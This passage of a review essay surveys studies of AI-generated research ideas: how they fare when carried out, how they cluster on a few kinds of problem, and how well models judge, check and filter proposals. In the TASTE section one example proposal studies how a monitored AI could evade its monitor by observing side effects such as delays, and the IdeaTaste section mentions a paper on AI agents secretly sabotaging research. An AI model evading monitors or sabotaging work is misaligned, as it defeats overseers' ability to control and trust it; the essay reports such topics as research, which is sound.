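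Carrying out an idea can also reveal that reviewers underrated it. One expert proposed using several language models together so that a system behaves as if it has forgotten dangerous knowledge. Reviewers gave the idea 4.0 for effectiveness, but the finished system beat the existing methods in most of its tests and received 7.0. Not every AI idea scored much lower after it was carried out. One for trimming irrelevant text from a model's input went from 5.0 to 4.8 for effectiveness.

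Reviewers scored effectiveness by whether a method outperformed established alternatives, so an experiment that convincingly shows a popular safety method fails could be very useful and still score low. The study is therefore better evidence about whether AI-generated methods work than about whether AI systems can find important questions.

### Was it a fair comparison?

The AI ideas went through much more selection than the human ones, since the agent chose its best from thousands of drafts while each expert submitted a single idea. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to May 2026, therefore treats the 2024 study as a comparison of two ways of generating and selecting ideas. This is arguably the right comparison for a laboratory deciding whether to use such an agent, because an agent can easily produce extra drafts. But the study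 does not show that a typical AI idea is more novel than a typical expert idea.

The experts probably did not submit their best ideas either, as researchers have good reason to keep those for their own papers. In a survey after the 2024 study, 37 of the 49 writers said they came up with their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. Better human ideas might have reduced or removed the AI lead in novelty, but the choice of human ideas cannot explain why the AI ideas later lost so much of their advantage.

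Poor execution might explain some of that fall. The people who carried out AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the expert ideas. But they knew their topics slightly better, and reviewers gave the two groups identical average scores for code quality and nearly identical ones for following the original plan. Dropouts are unlikely to have made much difference. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, 22 of them for personal reasons. The other had received an idea too vague to carry out without inventing the method.

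A more serious concern is that the ideas carried out may have differed by chance from the full set. The AI ideas that participants carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 and 5.57 for the two full AI groups in 2024. The expert ideas they carried out had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the expert ideas. If some of these AI ideas had scored well only because their first reviewers were generous, their scores would tend to fall with new reviewers whatever the experiments showed. Starting from the 2024 averages for all ideas would reduce the AI ideas' extra fall in effectiveness from 1.8 points to roughly one point. This correction is crude, but it suggests that the true gap may be smaller than the reported one.

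The rules also required participants to keep the original method to the end, even when an idea ran into trouble. This was necessary to test the ideas as written, but Alon considers changing direction a normal part of research, and researchers free to do so might have rescued some of the weaker ideas from either group.

The study also covered only 43 ideas, all about prompting, so it is a narrow basis for conclusions about AI-chosen research in general. Six of the ideas concerned safety, two from experts and four from the agent, which is too few to say how AI-generated ideas would fare in alignment research.

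### Evidence from newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and newer models write better proposals by at least one measure. The benchmark *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) compared 33 models under two conditions. In one, a model read a fixed set of titles and abstracts from a narrow subfield and wrote a hypothesis of 80 to 150 words. In the other, it received only the subfield's name and could call a literature search tool up to ten times. The scored tasks covered 40 subfields of computer science, physics, biology, chemistry and medicine.

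Three AI models scored each hypothesis for originality, impact, feasibility, clarity and specificity, with originality weighted most heavily. To keep the models from rating an idea as new only because they lacked information about earlier work, software first retrieved earlier papers on the subject, and the models had to justify their originality scores against those papers.

Models with later training cutoffs scored higher, by about 0.54 points per year with the fixed reading list and 1.16 points per year with search. Search helped the stronger models but often hurt the weaker ones. For example, GLM-5.1 rose from 5.13 to 6.33 with search, while the older Gemma-2 27B fell from 4.02 to 3.20.

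Searching mainly made the ideas more practical. In the main group of 28 models, it raised feasibility by an average of 1.21 points and clarity and specificity by smaller amounts, but it did not significantly change originality. These gains are relevant because vague plans and unsuitable data were among the main complaints about AI ideas in 2024. The improvement seems to depend on the process of searching. When Mo and colleagues gave models the papers that their own searches had found, but did not let them search, the scores were not significantly better than with the fixed reading list.

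Feasible ideas can be unoriginal. Llama-4 Maverick had the highest feasibility score of any model in the search condition, 6.87, but scored only 2.63 for originality. Someone choosing ideas mainly for feasibility would have favored this model, which ranked near the bottom overall.

It is unclear how closely these scores match expert judgment. As a check, Mo and colleagues rewrote award-winning papers as short hypotheses, which averaged 7.71, higher than any model's average with search. This suggests that the critics can identify some good ideas, though they may also have recognized the papers. Two of the three critics, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, were also the highest-scoring models with public weights. Mo and colleagues say that the originality scores have the least support from their checks against human judgment, and that the most important missing test is to have experts rate novelty directly.

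Nobody ran experiments to test the hypotheses. As an easier substitute, Mo and colleagues had an agent run a thought experiment on its draft and revise the draft in response. This raised a small model's average score from 4.82 to 5.42 but made no clear difference to the scores of the two strongest models tested. Writing three hypotheses and keeping the best one worked at least as well, so the thought experiments may have helped mainly by giving the model more computing time.

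Zhang and colleagues describe the same limitation across the field, where evaluators usually rate research ideas before there are any results. Some substitutes for results are weak. One benchmark estimates a plan's feasibility from the citations of papers related to each step, which measures how influential those papers are, not whether the steps would work together. In MLRC-Bench, by contrast, agents implement their own methods for seven machine-learning competitions, and hidden tests measure how well the methods perform. The correlation between the methods' novelty ratings and their measured effectiveness was -0.06, so the ratings were no use for predicting which methods would work. The ratings may still be accurate measures of novelty, as the survey points out, since a new method can perform badly.

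AI systems can now do some of the execution, which would make larger tests feasible. When Si and colleagues tried this in 2024, their agent produced code that ran but often skipped or altered steps of the proposed method, so its results were misleading. More recently, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that tests AI-generated ideas in language-model training experiments and uses the results to guide its search. Within ten rounds, it found training methods that clearly outperformed standard ones. This is good evidence that AI-generated ideas can work when a system can try many of them and keep the best, but it is less informative about whether the ideas that look best beforehand are the right ones to pursue.

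Neither AgentIdeaBench nor these automated experiments repeat the 2025 test, in which people carried out AI and expert ideas under the same rules, so they don't show how large the gap between an idea's appeal and its results is for current models. Better feasibility scores suggest that the gap may have narrowed. However, the 2024 agent's ideas also scored higher than the experts' ideas for expected effectiveness, and they lost that lead once people carried them out.

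## Why AI proposals cluster on a few kinds of problem

The reviewers in the Stanford studies scored proposals one at a time, so their scores don't measure how similar the proposals were to one another. An AI system can produce a hundred new ideas that are all of two or three kinds. Suppose an agent answers every request by proposing to combine two lines of work that nobody has combined before. Each proposal would pass a test of novelty, but the agent would never propose studying why a trusted method fails or whether a popular measurement is accurate. A laboratory that took its whole agenda from this agent would not study those questions.

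### Measuring how widely ideas spread

To detect this kind of narrowness, researchers can sort ideas into categories and compare the share in each. Total variation distance (TVD) compares two sets of ideas. If P(c) is the share of the first set that falls in category c, and Q(c) is the share of the second set, then

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

where the sum runs over all the categories. The result is the share of ideas in one set that would have to change category for the two sets to match.

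Normalized entropy describes a single set. With k categories, it is

H(P) = −(1 / log₂ k) Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

where an empty category adds nothing to the sum. It is 0 if every idea falls in one category and 1 if the ideas spread evenly over all of them.

Suppose eight human ideas and eight AI ideas fall into four categories: explaining a result, measuring something, repairing a fault and connecting two fields. The human ideas split 2, 2, 2, 2 and the AI ideas split 1, 1, 2, 4. The total variation distance (TVD) is half of (1/8 + 1/8 + 0 + 2/8), or 0.25, so two of the eight AI ideas would have to change category to match the human split. The human ideas are spread evenly, so their normalized entropy is 1. The AI ideas have an entropy of 3/8 + 3/8 + 4/8 + 4/8 = 1.75 bits, which is divided by the maximum, log₂ 4 = 2, to give a normalized entropy of 0.875.

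Two sets of ideas can have the same entropy and still differ greatly. If the human ideas had split 4, 2, 1, 1, both sets would have an entropy of 0.875, but half of the AI ideas would have to move to match the human split. Neither measure captures differences within a category, so both depend heavily on the choice of categories.

### Human and AI ideas from the same papers

Chen and colleagues used both measures to compare the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas from nine models. About half of the papers came from three machine-learning conferences and the rest from *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences. A language model summarized each paper's idea as a motivation and a method, then picked out a few earlier papers that seemed to have led to it. Each of the nine models read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed one idea in the same form.

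GPT-5.4-mini then assigned every idea one of seven kinds of motivation: a contradiction, a missing explanation, an overly narrow assumption, a lack of evidence, separate lines of work that someone could connect, a risk of failure, or a shortage of resources. It also assigned each idea one of seven kinds of method: combining existing work, extending its scope, making it more robust, developing formal theory, measuring something systematically, building a tool or system, or optimizing. Its labels agreed closely with the judgments of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers.

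Connecting separate lines of work was the motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas and, depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas. Combining existing work was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas. The table shows both measures for the human ideas and six of the models.

| Source | Motivation: distance from human ideas (TVD) | Motivation: entropy | Method: distance from human ideas (TVD) | Method: entropy |
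|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | – | 0.926 | – | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.348 | 0.758 | 0.227 | 0.874 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.351 | 0.737 | 0.211 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.382 | 0.658 | 0.368 | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.436 | 0.642 | 0.258 | 0.828 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.512 | 0.568 | 0.339 | 0.814 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.521 | 0.550 | 0.391 | 0.735 |

An entropy of 0.926 is about what six equally common categories would give, and 0.550 is about what three would give. Qwen3-8B's entropy is between the two. Of its 11,683 ideas, 5,807 were meant to connect separate work and 3,714 to supply a missing explanation, while only 121 started from a contradiction.

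GPT-5.4-mini also rated how precisely each idea identified a problem and how generic it was. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the human papers on both but still clustered, so poor writing does not explain the difference. More than a third of Sonnet's ideas would have needed a different kind of motivation to match the human distribution.

The clustering was much stronger in machine learning than in the natural sciences. For the machine-learning papers, the share of ideas about connecting separate work ranged from 58.7% to 82.3% across models, compared with 14.0% for humans. For the *Nature Communications* papers, it ranged from 24.3% to 54.2%, compared with 10.2% for humans. This is a bad sign for alignment research, most of which is a kind of machine learning, although Chen and colleagues did not examine it separately.

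The task itself may have encouraged the models to connect things. They received about six related papers and had to find a gap across them. The human authors presumably started from a problem, and a language model reconstructed their reading afterwards. Chen and colleagues also tried a more neutral prompt, which changed the results little, but it still asked for one idea from a set of papers. An agent that started from a failed experiment might propose a different mix of ideas.

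### What the models do, and whether reasoning helps

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini reduce each idea to one sentence without technical details, then grouped the sentences by main verb. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but only 2.4% of the human ideas. "Replace" was the main verb in 0.9% of the AI ideas and 9.1% of the human ones. The two models tended to take a common technical subject, such as analyzing several kinds of biological data together, and combine it with something closely related. Human authors more often changed one part of an existing method or separated two effects that others had treated as one.

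Giving the models more to read did not reduce the clustering. In a test on 1,000 papers, the same two models read the earlier papers in full and wrote their own summaries before proposing an idea. The number of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 456 to 551 for Qwen3-8B and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made the clustering worse. When Chen and colleagues switched it on for Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and the entropy of the ideas' motivations fell from 0.658 to 0.481. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 52.2% to 59.1% and the entropy fell from 0.683 to 0.620.

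A much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. The researchers gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and asked for hypotheses. The 19 models without reasoning produced similar hypotheses, but the seven reasoning models produced hypotheses about as varied as the human authors'.

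Both results could be right, because the two groups measured different things. Bao and colleagues used embeddings to measure how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues counted kinds of motivation. A reasoning model might cover more subjects and still propose to connect things most of the time. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning better, since they switched it on and off in the same model. But they did this for only two models, neither among the strongest now available.

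Bao and colleagues also found that models with and without reasoning neglect null hypotheses, by which they mean a researcher's bet that an expected effect does not exist. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed one much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors had proposed one, none of the models did. This neglect could matter a good deal in safety research, where it is useful to suspect that a popular safeguard does nothing.

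Models may propose few null hypotheses because they learn from the scientific literature, and scientists publish positive findings more readily than negative ones. Another possible cause is the later training that makes models agreeable to users, but Bao and colleagues found that models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. Nobody has tested whether the literature also explains why models prefer to connect separate work. Scientists often present their papers as filling a gap between earlier studies, so models could have learned the preference from them, but human authors read the same papers and connect separate work much less often.

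### Comparing proposals with the following year's research

Chen and colleagues chose what the models read, whereas *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) let agents search the literature themselves and compared their proposals with what human researchers did next. The study covered four areas of computer science: machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Each area had a set of 30,000 to 95,000 papers published up to the end of 2025 and a second set of 1,136 to 5,188 papers from January to August 2026. Agents built on six language models searched the older papers and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in all.

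Zhong and colleagues scored the proposals against the 2026 papers on citations and ideas. For citations, they found each document's closest counterpart in the other set and divided the number of references the two shared by the total number that appeared in either. For ideas, they used a language model to compare five parts of each document: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. They gave more weight to agreement on parts that human papers rarely share.

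Human researchers rarely match one another either. When Zhong and colleagues scored each 2026 paper against the others, the human papers averaged 10.5% to 13.9% on ideas, depending on the area. The AI proposals scored about 26% as high as the human papers on citations and 18% as high on ideas, so their absolute score for ideas was roughly 2%. The human level is a demanding standard because someone who published in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring, and the agents could not.

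The agents worked under four conditions. They were given only the area, a topic, a list of the area's common tasks and methods with the share of papers on each, or a topic and access to earlier agents' proposals. The condition strongly affected how varied their citations were but barely affected how well their proposals matched human research. More proposals also helped only slightly. When Zhong and colleagues increased the number from 300 per group to the number of human papers, up to 17 times more, the scores rose slowly and leveled off well below the human level.

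Zhong and colleagues had agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash write as many proposals on automated research as there were human papers, and labeled the task and method of each paper and proposal. The human papers covered 200 tasks. Agents that knew only the area covered 36, and those that could also see which tasks were popular covered 39. Agents with assigned topics covered 125, and those that could also see one another's proposals covered 192. Most of the breadth therefore came from the software that assigned the topics, not from the agents' own choices.

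Zhong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the main weakness of AI research taste is turning a known problem into a concrete approach. They point out that AI proposals match human papers on the problem far more often than on the approach. For example, some language models consist of many specialized parts, and fetching the parts that are not in fast memory slows them down. One 2026 paper retrained the component that chooses among the parts to favor recently used ones. An agent addressing the same problem left the model unchanged and proposed extra software to predict which parts it would need. Another agent proposed the same approach as the paper.

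The conclusion underrates the agents' difficulty with problems. Among the 2026 papers on automated research, 19.1% shared a problem with another 2026 paper, but the DeepSeek agents that chose freely had proposed the problems of only 2.1%. For approaches, the figures were 4.5% and 0.3%. The agents fell further short of the human level on approaches, relative to that level, but they were already far behind on problems. They may be able to name the same broad topics as human researchers without finding the specific questions that people go on to study.

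### Is matching human research a fair test?

A benchmark that rewards agreement with published papers might simply reward conformity. A proposal that no 2026 paper resembles could be a good idea that everyone else missed, and many published papers are not worth imitating. Zhong and colleagues accept that a high match does not by itself mean high quality. In their results, Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave it the lowest ratings.

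Zhong and colleagues used these ratings to examine whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities or weaker ideas. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. Half of each group had a counterpart in the other group. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall rating |
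|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals with a human counterpart | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| AI proposals without one | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |
| Human papers with an AI counterpart | 74.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 |
| Human papers without one | 76.3 | 72.4 | 49.0 |

The unmatched AI proposals scored lowest on all three measures. They were 26 points behind the corresponding human papers on expected success, compared with 15 points for the matched proposals. But both groups were about 11 points behind in the overall rating, so the evidence that unmatched proposals are worse comes mainly from reviewers' expectations of whether they would work.

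Such expectations are weak evidence. In the Stanford experiment, reviewers' scores for proposals were weak predictors of how the ideas turned out. The reviewers here also read each document's abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked. This probably exaggerates the human lead in expected success, though it would not explain why unmatched AI proposals scored below matched ones. The review was also not fully blind in practice, since reviewers labeled the document as AI-generated in 86% of reviews of AI proposals and 39% of reviews of human papers.

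Individual scores varied a good deal. A reviewer gave an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall rating of 75 and took it for a human paper. A reviewer gave 25 to an unmatched human paper on whether AI agents secretly sabotage the research they carry out, and took it for AI work. The review makes it unlikely that most unmatched proposals are neglected opportunities, but some could be, and reviewers might not recognize them.

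### When many groups rely on the same few models

Like a single model, each human author probably has narrow tastes, but thousands of authors can together cover many kinds of problem if their tastes differ. Suppose a field has ten kinds of problem and ten laboratories, each starting one project. Each laboratory picks its favorite kind half the time and otherwise chooses at random among the other nine. If every laboratory has a different favorite, together they will cover about seven kinds on average. If they all have the same favorite because they consult the same model, they will cover about five, even though each laboratory is equally narrow in both cases.

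Buying models from different companies would help only if the models tended to propose different ideas. When Chen and colleagues compared ideas based on the same earlier papers, those from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which come from different developers, were more similar to each other (0.83 on average) than to the human idea (0.72 and 0.78). *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a related finding that leading models from four companies tend to make the same mistakes in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8, apparently because they were trained on much the same text. Separate copies of one model can also converge, as happened among Anthropic's automated alignment researchers and in Fujimura's five runs, where the same technologies kept appearing.

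Scientists used other forms of AI long before language models, so evidence on science as a whole goes back further. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. They drew batches of papers, converted each title and abstract into an embedding, and measured the distance from the center of each batch to its most distant paper. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for those that did not. It was also smaller for AI papers in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields.

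Individual scientists seem to benefit from this kind of work. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. The narrowing was related to data, because scientists used AI disproportionately where data were plentiful. It was not related to how prominent or well funded a topic was.

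Hao and colleagues got the 4.63% figure by comparing papers that use AI with papers that do not, so it does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that share any family of methods might well be more alike than the rest. Most of the AI they counted was older machine learning, which scientists apply to problems they have already chosen. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, identified AI papers by a different method among 227 million scholarly works and also found them concentrated in fewer topics. Their study supports the pattern, but both groups took their papers from the same database, OpenAlex.

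Individual papers that use AI can still be unusually creative. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analyzed over a million papers and measured creativity by combining novelty with citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth on this measure. Those that applied existing AI tools did better at combining existing knowledge in unusual ways than at introducing new concepts. These results are compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, and the strength in combining knowledge resembles the preference for connecting existing work that Chen and colleagues found in language models.

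More capable AI might instead lead scientists to more novel research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two economic models by Gans in which this happens once AI is capable enough, while AI of limited ability draws scientists toward familiar work by making it easier. Whether current systems have reached that point has to be tested, and the newest evidence on language models still mostly suggests that they narrow the range of research.

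The most direct evidence comes from grant applications, in which researchers say what they want to study. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, estimated from word frequencies how much of each abstract a language model had written or revised. They covered public awards from two large US funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and confidential applications from two universities. They measured distinctiveness by how far each abstract was from projects the same agency had funded the year before. Awards with high language-model involvement ranked about 5 percentile points lower for distinctiveness at the NSF and 4 points lower at the NIH than awards with low involvement.

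These estimates compare each investigator's projects with the same investigator's other projects, so they do not simply reflect which scientists use language models. Writing style does not seem to explain them either, because the distinctiveness scores hardly changed when Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The direction of cause is less certain, because investigators might use a language model more often when writing up a safe project.

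At the NIH, applications with high language-model involvement were also about 4 percentage points more likely to receive funding, though there was no clear difference at the NSF. The NIH awards with more involvement led to about 5% more papers in the first year or two, but to no significant increase in highly cited papers. These results give investigators good reason to keep using language models, even if the agency ends up funding a narrower set of projects.

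## How well AI models judge which problems are worth pursuing

Systems that generate research ideas usually produce far more than anyone could pursue, so another language model often chooses among them. The Stanford agent wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, then ranked the ones left after filtering itself. In a system like this, the model that ranks the ideas influences the research agenda at least as much as the model that writes them.

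A simple model shows how much. Suppose the true value of an agent's proposals follows a bell curve, and the judge's scores have a correlation of r with that value. If the agent pursues the top-scoring proposal out of N, its value will on average be

r × m(N)

standard deviations above that of a typical proposal, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.5 for 10 proposals and 2.5 for 100. The correlation also determines how often the judge picks the better of two random proposals, which is ½ + arcsin(r)/π of the time. A judge that is right 77% of the time has a correlation of about 0.75, so its favorite out of 100 will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average. At 60% the gain falls to about 0.8, and at 50% writing the other 99 proposals achieved nothing.

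In this model, the judge's errors are random. If the judge instead consistently prefers something irrelevant, such as fashionable methods, a longer list mainly gives it more chances to find a very fashionable proposal.

### Choosing between proposals in AI safety

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a fellowship program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some more and kept 45 in total. The model then wrote and filtered new proposals until it had three for each question, or 135 in all. One proposal is to test whether a monitored AI system could evade its monitor more easily by observing side effects such as delays.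 The study would measure how much this information helps an attacker and identify which side effects are worth hiding.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them rated each set of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

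| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which would be 50% by guessing. Agreement was clearly above chance only when researchers were strongly confident in their judgments after the discussion, which was the case in just 65 comparisons.

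The benchmark therefore uses only the clearest cases. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart, and they limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, most of which combined proposals written for different questions. To estimate how well people would do, they randomly drew one score for each proposal from those given by the researchers in the other discussion pair. The proposal with the higher score matched the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. A more common measure, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs.

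The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model clearly above chance, though only narrowly. Each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank the models. Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for agents.

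Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs. Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' written justifications relied on the question in 42% of same-question pairs, compared with 5% of the others. When the question was hidden, the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

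Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but a preference for proposals that fit the question would be a serious fault in a judge of research problems. Good researchers sometimes answer a request by proposing to study something else, and a judge with this preference would tend to reject such proposals. Swapping the order of the two proposals in a pair also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

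Showing the models examples of researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. Models given examples often justified their choices with simple rules based on, for instance, which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such rules would be little use for judging an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### How good is the human standard?

The comparison between 77% and 60% is somewhat unfair to the models. The benchmark's answers come from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models had no such discussion. The benchmark also used only pairs on which somebody felt strongly. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, so there was hardly any shared preference for a model to predict. The study is good evidence that models miss some fairly clear human preferences, but it does not show that researchers can tell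 which of two ordinary proposals is better.

The researchers also had only 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Baig and colleagues analyzed transcripts of the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to one person not knowing about earlier work. More time would probably have prevented many of these. In another 23%, the researchers expected different answers to factual questions that experiments could eventually settle, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and might still disagree even with all the facts.

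Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not whether those preferences were right. In the Stanford execution study, experts' scores for proposals poorly predicted how the projects turned out.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders compared these proposals blind with condensed versions of well-known papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. The graders preferred the study designs of nearly all the models released since January 2026 to Snyder's, but usually thought they would learn more from his questions.

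However, the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in such a field, or that people may value a question partly because a person came up with it. Snyder's papers also had an advantage because they were highly cited, so other researchers had already found their questions useful. The result contrasts with Zhong and colleagues' view that AI systems are weaker at approaches than at problems. However, the two studies covered different fields, and Zhong and colleagues measured how closely proposals matched later papers rather than asking experts which they preferred.

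Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem and the results can be scored. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but tests only the experimental part. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem in AI development, a separate agent writes the code, and the model decides what to try next. Across eight such problems, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

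By this measure, the best models have been doubling their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. In these tasks, a model can use its score to judge whether its last choice was a good one, but no such score exists for the choice of problem. The efficiency gains alone are therefore not a good reason to let models choose problems as well, though a laboratory could easily take them as one.

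### Can the experiment answer the question?

A judge can also assess the narrower question of whether a proposal's planned experiments could test its hypothesis at all. Common faults include comparing a method with weak alternatives, using the wrong measure, and letting test data leak into training. Experts might agree more about these faults than about how important a problem is.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge 1,099 research proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound. The proposals came from a pool of 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately. The researchers kept only papers that reviewers agreed were clearly sound or clearly unsound, and used a language model to turn each one into a proposal without its results.

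In tests by Ho and colleagues, models given ordinary instructions approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. When told to treat a proposal as unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 had the best balance under the ordinary instructions but rejected every proposal under the strict ones. Claude Opus 4.6 judged better under the strict instructions, approving 66.4% of the sound proposals and 27.8% of the unsound ones. One sentence in a prompt can therefore determine whether an agent pursues most proposals or none, and the wording that works best for one model may be useless for another.

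Suppose an agent writes 100 proposals, of which 20 are sound. At the average rates, a judge with ordinary instructions would approve about 78 proposals, including 18 sound ones. A strict judge would approve about 23, including 7 sound ones. The strict judge saves a lot of computing power, but it rejects nearly two thirds of the sound proposals, and most of the proposals it approves are still unsound.

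The conference reviewers had seen the results, so they may have noticed faults that were not visible in the proposals. To account for this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same material the models were given. The models still approved 64.8% of those that the researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so these labels also contain errors, but those errors seem unlikely to explain the whole result.

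Models notice blatant faults in research proposals. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments badly mismatched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. But even an evaluator that searches earlier papers approved 65.7% of unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

Even a perfect ability to judge whether studies are sound would help little in deciding which ones are worth doing. A reviewer with that ability would approve all forty refusal studies in the earlier example, even though the company never examined how its model behaves when unobserved.

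### Is the idea new?

Many systems also filter ideas for novelty, typically by searching earlier papers and asking a language model whether any is too similar. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such checks on 1,060 proposals.

For one group, Liu and colleagues took papers from a 2026 conference and disguised each as a new proposal in four ways, from changing the voice to completely restructuring the text. A good novelty check should reject the disguised copy when the original is on its list of earlier papers, and accept it when the original is removed from the list. For the other group, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 3,000 ideas from papers published in 2025. The researchers kept 400 that had at least one contribution that appeared in papers after March 2026 and none that they had found in earlier papers. A good check should accept these ideas.

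The table names each check by the system it comes from. ClaimNov is the researchers' own alternative.

| Novelty check | Disguised copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford agent | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| The AI Scientist, second version | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
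| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The Stanford agent's check rejected nearly every proposal, which is why its result in the first column looks excellent. It rejected almost as many when there was no original to find. ScholarEval accepted everything, and AutoResearchClaw, which only compares wording, missed most of the copies. Some of these results depend on the pass mark that Liu and colleagues had to choose, because ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second version of The AI Scientist do not give a plain verdict.

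An overly strict novelty check wastes good ideas and changes the mix of research, because most useful studies build on something already known. It would probably reject a proposal to test an established safeguard on a new model, which shares most of its content with earlier papers, but may easily pass an odd combination of two unrelated methods.

ClaimNov is designed to avoid this by dividing a proposal into two or three claims and comparing each one with earlier work. A stronger model then uses all the comparisons to judge the proposal as a whole. When Liu and colleagues inserted one borrowed contribution into each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov accepted 91, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent and none for the Stanford agent's check. The model does need to judge the claims together, because when Liu and colleagues changed the rule to reject any proposal with a central claim that was already known,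 ClaimNov rejected 56.8% of the ideas that were later published.

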